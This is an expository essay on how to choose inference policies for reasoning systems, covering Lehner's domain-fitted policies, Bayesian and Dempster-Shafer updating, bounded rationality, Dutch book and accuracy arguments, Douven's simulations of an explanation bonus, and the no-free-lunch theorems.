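# Choosing an inference policy to fit the problem, and modelling agents that are imperfectly rational

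## What an inference policy is, and the proposal to fit it to the domain

An inference policy is a fixed procedure that a system uses to turn evidence into beliefs for every problem of some class. For example, a hospital's diagnostic program takes in a patient's symptoms and test results and assigns a degree of belief to each candidate disease, following the same steps for every patient. A policy's domain is the class of problems it will be used on, together with its sources of evidence, its users and the consequences of error. Paul Lehner (1989) proposed in *Inference Policies* that designers should fit the policy to the domain, and that the resulting policy need not follow any general theory of rational inference. Many researchers held, and many still hold, that every reasoner should treat evidence according to one theory, usually probability theory.

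Under this proposal, a designer still has to set requirements, choose a procedure, test it, and decide how much computation it should use. A related problem arises when a system must reason about people or machines that have inference policies of their own, often poor ones.

### Credences, Bayes' rule and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). A set of credences is coherent when it agrees with the rules of probability, so that a credence of 0.3 in rain goes with a credence of 0.7 in no rain. Bayes' rule covers change. When evidence E arrives, the new credence in a hypothesis H equals the old credence in H conditional on E:

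P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Glenn Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, used an example to show what such an update needs. Fred comes in and says that the streets are slippery. Experience has shown that Fred reports truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. To apply Bayes' rule, the listener also needs a prior credence that the streets are slippery, independent of Fred's report, and a probability that a careless remark of his is true.

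Suppose these are 0.1 and 0.5. Out of 1,000 mornings, 100 are slippery, and Fred says so on 90 of them, 80 times truthfully and 10 times by luck. On the other 900 mornings, he speaks carelessly 180 times and wrongly announces slippery streets in half of those cases, or 90 times. His announcement is therefore true on 90 of the 180 mornings he makes it, so the listener's credence should rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

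The usual theory of how to act on a credence is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* writes as V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ). You multiply the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose wearing boots has a utility of −3 in any weather, while wearing ordinary shoes has a utility of 0 on a good street and −20 on a slippery one. At a credence of 0.1 that the street is slippery, the shoes have an expected utility of −2 and are the better choice. Fred's remark raises that credence to 0.5, which lowers the shoes' expected utility to −10 and makes the boots the better choice.

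In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Eric Horvitz (1987) divided reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, updating beliefs and deciding. The axioms of probability and utility apply only to the last two, so a designer who accepts every axiom must still choose which propositions a system should represent, and in how much detail.

### The dispute over expert systems

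Lehner was writing during a dispute over how expert systems should handle uncertainty. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, some of which hold only sometimes. Most of their builders avoided standard probability. The medical program MYCIN attached "certainty factors" to its rules, and PROSPECTOR, built for mineral exploration, combined its numbers by a partly Bayesian scheme. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Shafer (1987) traced this reluctance to modularity. An engineer can add or remove an if-then rule without changing the others, whereas a Bayesian design rigidly fixes which probabilities it requires. Shafer added that in most applications some of those probabilities are not available.

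Defenders of probability criticized the rival schemes. Wise and Henrion (1985), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, complained that certainty factors seemed useful but had no precise meaning. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, gave them one by showing that they could be read as probabilities, and took this as support for the view that probability suffices. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, called the rival schemes unnecessary. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, issued the challenge that anything the alternatives could do, probability could do better.

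Shafer's own alternative was the theory of belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory. It assigns probabilities to the answers to a related question (is Fred being truthful?) and supports a conclusion only to the extent that those answers imply it. If Fred is truthful, the streets must be slippery. If he is careless, they may or may not be. His remark therefore gives 0.8 support to "slippery" and none to "not slippery", and the remaining 0.2 stays uncommitted. The calculation uses no prior and no guess about how often careless remarks are true. The Bayesian figure of 0.5 depends on both. Raising the chance that a careless remark is true from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the figure to about 0.84, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces the figure to about 0.34. Shafer thought the Bayesian argument was the better one if the listener had good evidence for the prior and the guess, and the weaker one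 otherwise.

Belief functions also have a rule for pooling evidence, called Dempster's rule. Suppose a thermometer, 99% likely to be working, shows a temperature at which ice could not form on streets with that much traffic. This contradicts Fred, so the rule eliminates the possibility that both are reliable, which had a probability of 0.792, and rescales the other probabilities. That leaves support of 0.95 for "not slippery" and 0.04 for "slippery". An engineer can add or drop a source without rebuilding the system, but only if the sources are independent. If Fred can see the thermometer and tends to give unreliable reports when it breaks, the engineer has to model that connection, much as a Bayesian would.

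A third camp did not use numbers. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, gave formal rules for conclusions that a reasoner adopts without contrary information and may later withdraw. Such a system concludes that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, then withdraws the conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin.

Shafer expected Bayesian designs to suit systems that people use repeatedly under constant conditions, and belief functions to suit systems that draw on an unusual mixture of experience each time they are used. This view already ties the choice of method to the conditions of use, though the choice is still among established theories.

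### Lehner's proposal and the two experts

Lehner removed that last restriction. In this approach, designers first examine the problems, evidence and users that the system is likely to encounter. They derive requirements from these, then look for a procedure that meets them. An established theory will often supply one, which Lehner calls a standard policy. If none does, the designers may use a nonstandard policy, a procedure that matches no theory of inference taken seriously in the literature.

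His opening example, which he admits is artificial, is a system that advises a human decision maker. Its only evidence is what two experts believe. Each expert is reliable (now usually called "calibrated"), meaning that about a proportion X of the statements the expert believes to degree X are true. The first expert's judgments are generally more extreme (closer to 0 or 1) than the second's. Nobody knows how much of their information the experts share. The designers want the system's output to be reliable too, so that users can take its degrees of belief at face value and tell more easily when to accept its advice.

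Lehner's suggested policy is to ignore the second expert and pass on whatever the first one says.

The obvious alternatives, multiplying the odds and averaging the reports, are each unreliable in some cases. Take questions on which "true" and "false" are equally likely beforehand, and suppose that both experts report a probability of 0.8 for "true". If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the right credence is about 0.94. If the second expert merely repeats what the first one knows, the second report adds nothing and the right credence is still 0.8. A system that multiplies the odds will give 0.94 even in the repeating case, where it will be right only 80% of the time. A system that averages the two reports will give 0.8 even in the independent case, where it will be right about 94% of the time. Passing on the first expert's 0.8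 is reliable in both cases, because that expert's statements at 0.8 come true about 80% of the time whatever the second expert knows.

The choice of the first expert also matters. Someone can be perfectly reliable on these questions just by answering 0.5 to everything, which is no help at all. Between two reliable sources, the one with more extreme judgments generally separates true statements from false ones better.

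The policy still discards information. When the first expert says 0.8 and the second says 0.3, a sensible person would want to know the second opinion, but the system suppresses it. Lehner grants that the policy looks poor on individual problems but defends it for the domain as a whole.

Lehner says it is unclear how anyone could merge the two sources and keep the output reliable, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible. A Bayesian designer could assign probabilities to the possible degrees of overlap and compute a blended answer, although that answer will be reliable only if the guess about overlap is roughly right. The designers could also collect a few hundred past questions that both experts had answered, look up the truth, and estimate the overlap directly. The case for ignoring the second expert would then mostly disappear. So the example depends on the designers not knowing the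 overlap, which they can sometimes remedy, and on their requiring reliability, which they might not. Lehner himself finds it hard to imagine a non-Bayesian system being appropriate where the domain calls for single numbers and the goal is to minimise error. His example works because its goal is reliability, which doesn't always go with accuracy.

Despite these objections, there is still a distinction between how the designers reason and how their chosen policy works. The designers reason about the domain in an ordinary probabilistic way, asking how often each candidate policy would give satisfactory results. The policy they choose does not itself update on all the evidence by Bayes' rule. Lehner saw no conflict between this and the view that a rational person's credences should be coherent. Bayesians argue that coherence and Bayes' rule are compulsory. Whether their arguments apply only to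 the designer or also to the designer's machine is a separate question.

### A theory, a procedure and a model

Inference policies, theories of ideal belief and models of agents are easy to confuse. An inference policy is a procedure for an actual system to run. A theory of ideal belief specifies the credences a reasoner should have given the evidence, however hard they are to work out. A model of an agent describes how that agent reasons, including its mistakes.

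The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel distinction between normative, prescriptive and descriptive theories, and explains it with arithmetic. The normative theory is Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers by succession and induction. They set the standard for a correct sum but are useless as a lesson plan. A prescriptive theory is like a good curriculum, which depends on that standard and also on what the students can manage, so seven-year-olds and adults need different ones. A descriptive theory is a psychologist's account of how children actually add, which has to include their wrong answers.

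Theories of ideal belief, inference policies and models of agents should be judged by different tests. Default logic is a poor theory of ideal belief. Given a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, a default reasoner can conclude of each ticket that it will lose, and so believe that no ticket will win. Lehner accepted this kind of criticism, but still thought default logic was a reasonable policy for domains where people arrange the clues to be helpful and mistakes come to light in time to be undone. A model should match the agent it describes, so a good model of a novice chess player makes the same blunders as the novice, even though this makes it a poor guide to choosing one's own moves.

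### Limited agents, from inside and outside

Bounded rationality is reasoning and choice under limits of time, memory, knowledge or computing power. The idea comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of his day assumed that an agent could value every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and either know what each option would lead to or assign probabilities to its possible results. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) found no evidence that people do, or could, perform these computations in complex situations. He proposed a simpler rule, now called "satisficing", in which the agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it.

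Simon's main illustration is a man selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must answer each before seeing the next. If he knew the probabilities of all future offers, he could compute the ideal acceptance price for each day, which equals what he could expect to get by waiting. For example, if he must sell by tomorrow and expects tomorrow's best offer to average $18,000, he should refuse anything lower today. Real sellers seldom know those probabilities. Simon's seller starts with a high price and adjusts it up or down as offers come in, until he gets one he can accept, without computing any probabilities.

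Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of eight moves by each side from the middle of a chess game. By looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position, rather than for the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried. The method depends on chess having enough positions that a player can recognise as won.

Simon's 1956 sequel was about that dependence on the environment. It describes a toy organism whose only goal is to eat. As *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* summarises the model, the organism explores until it finds food, eats, and rests once its energy is above the level it needs. Its survival depends as much on how food is scattered as on its own makeup. In a passage that *Embodying Bounded Rationality* quotes, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell later compared these two factors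 to the blades of a pair of scissors and said that a theory of thinking has to analyse both the task and the limits of whoever faces it.

Simon thought his definitions might help to explain how people and organisations behave, and might suggest how to design computers for problems too large to solve exactly. In the design case, the limited agent is the computer itself, and the designer wants the best results that its limits allow. Horvitz argued that in medical systems where delay is dangerous, a rough method can have a higher expected value than exact probabilistic reasoning that takes too long, even by strict Bayesian standards.

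Someone observing another person's limits wants to describe them accurately, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the house seller takes $16,000 on Monday, and on Tuesday a buyer appears who would have paid $25,000. If the observer assumes that the seller foresaw everything, she must conclude that he preferred less money or was desperate to sell by Monday night. But if she knows that he accepts the first offer above $15,000, she can suppose that he likes money as much as anyone else does.

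## Do the arguments for Bayesian reasoning rule out other policies?

Bayesians have argued that every reasoner should have coherent credences and update them by Bayes' rule. Their arguments appeal to betting, accuracy and the quality of later decisions. If these arguments apply to a machine as well as to its designer, Lehner's nonstandard policies are mistakes.

### Bets that lose in every case

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in a statement A and 0.6 in not-A. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is true and 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is false. The two tickets cost 1.20 and together return exactly 1, so she loses 0.20 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets of this kind in the 1920s and 1930s to argue that credences should be coherent.

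In the 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to updating. Suppose an urn holds three balls, either two violet and one green or two green and one violet, and Ann thinks the two cases equally likely. She will draw one ball. By Bayes' rule, a violet ball should raise her credence that the urn is mostly violet from 1/2 to 2/3. Ann plans to raise it to 3/4 instead, because a mostly violet urn would explain a violet ball so well. If the ball is green, she plans to raise her credence that the urn is mostly green to 3/4.

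A bookmaker who knows her plan can profit from it. Before the draw, he buys two tickets from her for $16 each, a fair price by her current credences. One pays $24 if the urn is mostly violet, but the sale is cancelled if she draws green. The other pays $24 if the urn is mostly green, but the sale is cancelled if she draws violet. After the draw, one sale is cancelled, and he offers to sell her back the other ticket for $18, a fair price by her new credence. She loses $2 whichever colour she draws.

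Ann could look ahead and refuse the last trade. But if the bookmaker drops his price slightly below $18, the ticket will be a bargain by her own credences, so refusing it means giving up expected utility as well. She could also change her prior. If she assumed that a mostly violet urn gives a violet ball with probability 3/4, Bayes' rule itself would give her a credence of 3/4, and the bookmaker could not exploit her. But she knows that two of the three balls in such an urn are violet, so the probability is 2/3.

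Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, answers that a foreseeable loss is not always irrational. People who eat in restaurants know they will end up with less money than if they had cooked at home, and they go because they get something in return. A non-Bayesian rule might also bring benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. This is a fair reply, especially for a machine that will never meet a bookmaker who knows its program. The bets do show that Ann is inconsistent, since she puts two prices on the same ticket in the same circumstances, but how much that matters depends on how well her rule serves her in other ways.

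### Accuracy

Other arguments for Bayes' rule are based on how close credences are to the truth instead of on betting losses. One common measure, the Brier score, sums the squared errors. Ann's credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A get a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would get 0.50 either way, so her incoherent credences are less accurate in every possible case.

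The usual argument for updating by Bayes' rule is about expected accuracy. Once Ann has drawn a violet ball, her original credences imply a probability of 2/3 that the urn is mostly violet. Under that probability, a credence of 2/3 has an expected squared error of 0.222, compared with 0.229 for her planned credence of 3/4. Bayes' rule also gives the best expected accuracy for any other prior and evidence, and for any measure under which coherent people expect their own credences to score best. Another version of the argument does not use expectations. It shows that anyone who combines a prior with a non-Bayesian rule could have chosen a different prior, updated it by Bayes' rule, and had greater total accuracy in every possible case.

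Douven objects that the argument from expected accuracy covers only the next update, assessed from a point of view that the reasoner is about to abandon. But the result extends to a series of future updates, whatever weight the reasoner gives each one. He also objects that the right way to score accuracy depends on what the credences are for. This objection is harder to dismiss for inference policies. Lehner points out that the accuracy argument assumes an additive score, which sums the errors on separate judgments. Reliability, which his designers wanted for their two-expert system, is a property of all the system's judgments taken together.

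### Brown's theorem

The strongest argument for Bayes' rule is about decisions. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a reasoner who is about to receive free evidence should expect to choose at least as well by updating on it with Bayes' rule as by ignoring it. Brown generalised this in 1976 by comparing Bayes' rule with every other way of updating.

Let p(w) be the prior credence in each possible world w, and let a(w) be the utility of act a in that world. The reasoner will learn one of several mutually exclusive propositions, update on it, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility under the new credences. The proof takes three steps.

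1. Suppose the evidence is E. Bayes' rule gives each world in E a new credence of p(w)/p(E), and gives every other world 0. The act b that the Bayesian then chooses has the highest possible value of Σ p(w)a(w)/p(E), summed over the worlds in E.
2. Since p(E) is the same for every act, b also has the highest possible value of Σ p(w)a(w) over those worlds. If a rival rule leads to some other act r, then Σ p(w)b(w) ≥ Σ p(w)r(w).
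3. This holds for each piece of evidence that might arrive. Adding up the inequalities gives the prior expected utility of using Bayes' rule on the left, and that of using the rival rule on the right.

So a reasoner, judging by her prior, expects Bayes' rule to guide her later choice at least as well as any rival. The proof also works for a lifetime of decisions, provided that she can always tell from her evidence which decision she faces.

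The example of Fred and the slippery streets shows how much this can raise expected utility. Someone who ignores Fred always wears shoes and has an expected utility of −2. A Bayesian wears boots on the 180 mornings in 1,000 when Fred says that the streets are slippery, and loses 3 units of utility each time. On the other 820 mornings, she wears shoes, and on 10 of them she meets a slippery street and loses 20 units. Her expected utility is therefore −0.74.

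A cruder rule does just as well here. Suppose a listener believes whatever Fred says about the streets. His credence after a warning is 1, when it should be 0.5, but he wears boots on exactly the same mornings as the Bayesian. By the theorem, no rule has a higher expected utility than Bayes' rule, but many rules can tie with it, and some of those may be much easier to build.

### What a designer may lack

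Brown's theorem depends on conditions that a designer may be unable to meet. It adds up the utilities of the final choices without subtracting anything for the time or computing power that the update takes.

It also requires a usable prior that assigns a probability to every combination of evidence and outcome. Lehner's designers had no figure for how much information their two experts shared. Even with a complete prior, the theorem only guarantees expected performance under that prior. If Fred is really a habitual liar, a listener who trusts him 80% of the time will do worse than one who ignores him.

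The last condition is that whoever acts on the new credences must maximise expected utility. A decision aid passes its credences to a person, who may decide in some other way. For example, a doctor might refuse to treat any patient until the aid gives the diagnosis a credence of at least 90%.

If all these conditions hold and the only aim is to get the best decisions on average, the theorem applies directly to the designer's choice of policy. By her own credences, she can do no better than a machine that updates her prior by Bayes' rule. If any condition fails, the same kind of reasoning may lead her to choose a different policy. Lehner bases his reply to the Bayesians on this possibility. Since coherent reasoning about a domain can lead her to choose an incoherent procedure for use within it, he thinks a Bayesian is inconsistent to insist that the Bayesian policy must always be best.

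Lehner's discussion of default rules illustrates how a designer reasons. An engineer who gives a program the rule "if it is a bird, conclude that it flies" presumably believes that most of the birds the program will meet can fly. The program stores no probabilities, but the engineer used one to justify the rule. Suppose she adds a second default rule, "if it is a penguin, conclude that it does not fly", and tells the program that Tweety is a penguin and therefore a bird. Some default logics then allow two sets of conclusions, one in which Tweety flies and one in which he does not.

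This is a fault according to probability theory. If 99% of penguins cannot fly, the probability that a penguin flies is at most 1%, whatever proportion of birds in general can fly. The rule about birds is irrelevant once Tweety is known to be a penguin, so the program isn't doing what its engineer intended.

Lehner concedes that he feels compelled to reason probabilistically about how often his algorithms will work, so his reply gives no reason to abandon Bayesian reasoning when choosing a policy. It also shifts some of the difficulty to the designer, who needs credences about the domain as a whole. Her task is often easier than the machine's, because she can take her time and may have records of past cases. But if she knows almost nothing about the domain, she has no better basis for choosing a policy than the machine has for choosing a prior.

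### A bonus for the best explanation

Douven makes a more direct challenge, with a rule that he thinks sometimes beats Bayes' rule. It adds a fixed bonus c to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence so far:

new credence in H = [P(H) × P(E | H) + bonus for H] / [the sum of the same expression over all the hypotheses]

The best explanation gets a bonus of c, and the rest get 0. Hypotheses that tie for best share the bonus. Setting c to 0 gives Bayes' rule. Ann's plan for the urn follows this formula with a bonus of 1/6. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen first sketched the bonus rule in 1989 to criticise it.

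People seem to update in roughly this way. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, reanalysed an experiment in which 26 people watched an experimenter draw ten balls from one of two urns. After each draw, they judged how well each urn explained the balls so far and how likely it was that the balls came from the first urn. The correct probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation in people's credences. Adding their judgments of explanation raised this to 90%. This result doesn't show whether people would do better if they stopped updating this way.

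To find out whether the bonus helps, Douven simulated a coin whose bias, its chance of landing heads, could be any of 11 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both rules started with equal credence in each bias. The bonus of 0.05 went to the bias closest to the proportion of heads so far. After one toss that lands heads, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.18 that the coin always lands heads, and the bonus rule gives 0.26. For each bias, Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when the credence in the true bias first passed 0.9, and when it passed 0.9 for good.

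The bonus rule was usually faster. Its most common crossing point was around the 100th toss whatever the coin's bias, while the most common crossing point for Bayes' rule was mostly much later. For a coin that always lands heads, Douven reports that Bayes' rule passes 0.9 after 23 tosses and the bonus rule after 14. Exact calculation gives 22 and 12, which slightly increases the bonus rule's advantage.

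The bonus may go to a false hypothesis. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, the chance of exactly five heads is about 25%, so about three times out of four the bonus after the tenth toss goes to a wrong bias. Averaged over the 500 tosses, the bonus rule had a worse Brier score than Bayes' rule for most biases, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even so, the accuracy theorem guarantees that Bayes' rule has the better expected score when all 11 biases are equally likely, and a simulation can only estimate the size of the advantage.

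The measure of speed is also a poor guide to which rule to use, because it ranks some bad rules first. Suppose a rule does nothing for nine tosses, then after the tenth puts all its credence on the bias that equals the proportion of heads so far, and never changes again. Its credence in the truth can pass 0.9 only at the tenth toss, so its most common crossing point is 10, far earlier than that of either of Douven's rules. With a fair coin, it is right about 25% of the time and permanently wrong otherwise. A deliberately worse version, which chooses the bias one step above the observed proportion, is right about 21% of the time with a fair coin, and its most common crossing point is still 10.

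In later simulations with up to 1,000 tosses, Douven compared the two rules' Brier scores at five points. At each point, the bonus rule was more likely to have the better score, but its lead was usually small, and when Bayes' rule was ahead it was ahead by a lot. He suggests that someone could reasonably prefer to be more accurate most of the time. Few people would reason this way about money, because the same reasoning would support taking a bet that wins $1 nine times in ten and loses $100 on the tenth.

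### Doctors who act at 90%

Douven agrees that speed and accuracy mean little in the abstract, and his best evidence comes from a simulation in which both affect whether patients live. Doctors in an intensive care unit receive one test result per time step and use these to choose among 11 hypotheses about a patient's condition. The patient's risk of death rises with time, though the right treatment lowers it and a wrong one raises it further. Each doctor treats the patient as soon as her credence in some hypothesis passes 0.9.

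Each simulation began with 200 doctors, 50 for each of four updating rules: Bayes' rule, the fixed bonus, Good's rule and Popper's rule. Good's and Popper's rules raise or lower the Bayesian credence depending on how much more or less probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. Every non-Bayesian doctor had a randomly chosen c of up to 0.25. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, the half whose patients had the best average survival stayed on, and a copy of each was added. Douven repeated this for 100 generations and ran the whole simulation 100 times.

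No Bayesian doctor was left at the end of any run. The fixed bonus was the most common rule in the final generations, with Popper's rule a distant second. Users of the fixed bonus had an average survival rate of 87.3%, compared with 87.2% for Popper's rule and 87.1% for Good's. But the bonus needed careful tuning. Its users did much worse than the Bayesians at first, because most of their bonuses were far too large, and in some runs they died out. Where they survived, their average bonus fell to about 0.01. When Douven changed how the risk of death rose over time, Popper's rule came first, and the Bayesians still disappeared.

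The fixed threshold is the weak point of the comparison. Suppose the right treatment halves a patient's risk of death, and a wrong one moves it halfway to 100%. At the last time step, the patient has a 40% risk of death and the doctor has a credence of 0.7 in the leading hypothesis. If she treats, there is a 70% chance that the risk falls to 20% and a 30% chance that it rises to 70%, which gives an overall risk of 35%. She should treat, but the simulated doctor does nothing because her credence is below the threshold of 0.9. A doctor who maximised expected utility would use a threshold that changed with the patient's condition. Brown's theorem is about doctors who maximise expected utility, and the simulation doesn't include any.

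The bonus makes credences rise faster, so the doctors who use it act earlier. A lower threshold would have a similar effect. Douven let the size of the bonus evolve but kept the threshold fixed, which left the Bayesians with nothing to adjust. A fairer test would let both evolve.

The result is still useful to someone designing a decision aid, though. Douven chose a fixed threshold because studies of clinical practice had found that one predicts physicians' decisions well. If the users of a diagnostic program will wait for 90% credence before acting, whatever the patient's condition, and nobody can change their habits, then a program that slightly exaggerates its credences may save lives. The designer would establish this by comparing expected survival under each policy. This is a quantitative version of Lehner's argument, and it works because one of the conditions of Brown's theorem fails.

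### Later simulations

Other researchers have since tried similar rules in harder settings. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Uncertain Evidential Situations*, Trpin and Pellert consider two observers who watch a coin being tossed in dim light and are only partly sure how each toss landed. Bayes' rule does not directly cover this case, so one observer uses the standard extension, Jeffrey's rule. It averages the credences that would follow from heads and from tails, weighted by how likely each outcome now seems. The other observer uses the same rule with a bonus of 0.1.

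In 55,000 simulations of up to 1,500 tosses, the first credence to pass 0.95 was in the true bias 49% of the time with the bonus and 16% without it. It was in a false bias 30% of the time with the bonus and 24% without it. In the remaining runs, no credence passed 0.95. The average Brier penalty after 1,000 tosses was 0.02 with the bonus and 1.06 without it.

Much of that huge difference comes from how the simulation handles uncertainty. Whenever the observers are 80% sure that a coin landed heads, it did. The bonus depends on the proportion of tosses that looked more like heads than tails, which is therefore the true proportion of heads. The observer without a bonus never uses that figure. If the coin always lands heads and she is 80% sure each time, her estimate of the probability of heads settles near 0.8 and she stops learning. A Bayesian who knew how accurate her glimpses were could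 treat each one as evidence and would not get stuck.

In *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, Dellsén and Trpin study a related question using a more realistic set-up, in which an observer who is 80% sure of an outcome has a 20% chance of being wrong.

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, moved from coins to a model of an asset market, in which traders with different strategies push a price up and down. They compared Bayes' rule with several methods that turn the quality of an explanation into a credence. Each method had to recover two of the model's settings from the prices the model produced, choosing among 289 combinations. In 20 scenarios, one explanation-based method came first 15 times and Bayes' rule 3 times. The researchers concluded that sweeping claims for either approach are unjustified.

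With equal priors, the winning method is equivalent to squaring each hypothesis's likelihood, P(E | H), and then rescaling, so it favours the leading hypothesis more strongly than Bayes' rule does. Each test used as evidence only the outcome that the true settings were most likely to produce. Real data are sometimes misleading, and overconfidence is harmful when they are. These tests do not contradict the accuracy theorem, because the theorem averages over all possible outcomes.

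Douven also ran simulations with Sylvia Wenmackers in which members of a group update on their own evidence and then average their credences with those of members who hold similar views. For most biases, some version of the bonus rule ended up more accurate than Bayes' rule. But averaging is a poor way to learn from other people. Suppose Ann and Bob have identical urns and each draws a violet ball. Each now has a credence of 2/3 that the urns are mostly violet, so the average is also 2/3. Two violet balls justify a credence of 4/5, which Ann, if she were a Bayesian, could work out from Bob's report if she knew how he had reached it. In these groups, the bonus may partly make up for the evidence that averaging loses.

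In several of these studies, the bonus does well when some other part of the procedure is faulty or fixed. Designers often can't change such parts, so these results are a reason to test non-Bayesian policies. They are much weaker evidence against Bayes' rule as an account of what a reasoner should believe.

### Standards and procedures

One way to reconcile the two sides is to treat Bayesian theory as a standard for evaluating procedures, without requiring anyone to follow it as a procedure. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A utilitarian may hold that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because people who calculate make mistakes and find excuses. The advice is good if following it leads to more happiness than the alternatives would.

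Some philosophers already think of inference to the best explanation as a rule of thumb that approximates Bayesian reasoning. As Dellsén and Trpin describe the view, people rely on it because they cannot give a precise credence to every relevant proposition or update all their credences whenever evidence arrives. On this reading, Douven's doctors are a counterexample to the claim that everyone should always follow Bayes' rule as a procedure, but not to the claim that expected utility is the right way to compare procedures.

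Critics doubt that such a standard is very useful. Douven cites arguments that limited beings cannot reach the Bayesian ideal, and that it isn't clear which steps would bring them closer. He prefers ecological rationality, the view that a strategy is rational to the degree that it succeeds in the environment where someone uses it. The psychologist Shira Elqayam, whose work he draws on, argues that no single set of norms fits every person and situation.

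Douven also mentions a survey in which Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics about the usefulness of prostate cancer screening. They found no correlation between the coherence and the accuracy of people's credences, and the most coherent person was also the least accurate. This is a warning against testing a system for coherence alone. It does not contradict the theorems, since someone can reason perfectly coherently from bad information.

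The ecological approach also needs a way to measure success. Douven ranked his doctors by the average survival rate of their randomly generated patients, which estimates expected utility with known probabilities. So his test applies the standard that the two-level reading recommends, although he could call it a plain count of lives saved and draw no conclusion about credences.

A harder problem for the two-level reading is that the standard can't rank policies until someone supplies a goal and a description of the domain. Lehner's designers, who wanted reliability, could not simply add up expected utilities case by case. Douven could rank his rules because he had written the program that generated the patients. Designers of real systems have to estimate what their domain is like, and two designers with different estimates could install different policies even if neither made an error in reasoning.

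## Can one rule of induction serve every domain?

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule still needs a prior, and the arguments for the rule are compatible with almost any. Suppose a village has three wells, each either safe or unsafe. A chemist tests the first two and finds both safe. Before testing, she gave a probability of 0.4 to all three being safe, 0.4 to all three being unsafe, and split the remaining 0.2 equally among the six mixed cases. Her credence that the third well is safe therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.92. Her colleague has the same prior, except that he swaps "safe" and "unsafe" for the third well. After the same two tests, his credence that the third well is unsafe is 0.92. Both are coherent and have followed Bayes' rule.

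If some prior or non-Bayesian rule generalised well from data in every domain, a designer could use it without studying her own domain, and Lehner's proposal would be mostly unnecessary.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that no rule does better than any other if every possible world counts equally. The theorem is about a finite set of inputs, a finite set of outputs, and an unknown target function f that assigns an output to each input. A learning algorithm receives m correct examples of f and returns a guess about the whole function. Its error C is the proportion of inputs outside the examples on which the guess is wrong. The theorem states that, for every possible value c of the error, the sum over all targets

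Σ P(C = c | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. In other words, when you average uniformly over all targets, every algorithm has the same chance of each level of error on inputs it has not seen.

The wells are a small example. There are eight ways for three wells to be safe or unsafe. If the chemist finds the first two safe, two of the eight remain. The last well is safe in one and unsafe in the other, so whatever she guesses is right in exactly one of them. The same holds for each of the four possible results of her two tests. An algorithm here is a list of four guesses, one for each result, so there are 16 possible algorithms. Each is right in exactly four of the eight cases.

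Some of the algorithms that tie are absurd. Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. You hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert's theorem implies that the two have the same average error on new inputs.

The probability of each target breaks the tie. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert writes an algorithm's performance as an inner product, the sum of two lists multiplied item by item. For the wells, one list holds the probabilities of the eight cases, and the other has a 1 for each case the algorithm gets right and a 0 for each it gets wrong. Every algorithm has four 1s, so its performance depends only on which cases they fall in. One algorithm expects the last well to match the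 first two when those agree, and guesses "safe" when they differ. Under the chemist's prior, it is right 87% of the time. If it expected a mismatch instead, it would be right 13% of the time. Under her colleague's prior, the two figures are reversed.

### What the uniform average assumes

The obvious objection is that nobody should average uniformly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The chemist might test 999 of a village's 1,000 wells and find them all safe. If every assignment of "safe" and "unsafe" to the wells was equally likely beforehand, her credence that the last one is safe should still be 1/2. All algorithms tie under this assumption because the data carry no information about untested cases.

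She could also be even-handed by treating every possible *number* of safe wells, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely. Her credence that the last well is safe would then be 1,000/1,001. This assumption seems much more sensible for wells, but it would be a poor one for gas molecules. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, points out that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict a prior uniform over frequencies. The appropriate kind of even-handedness therefore depends on the domain.

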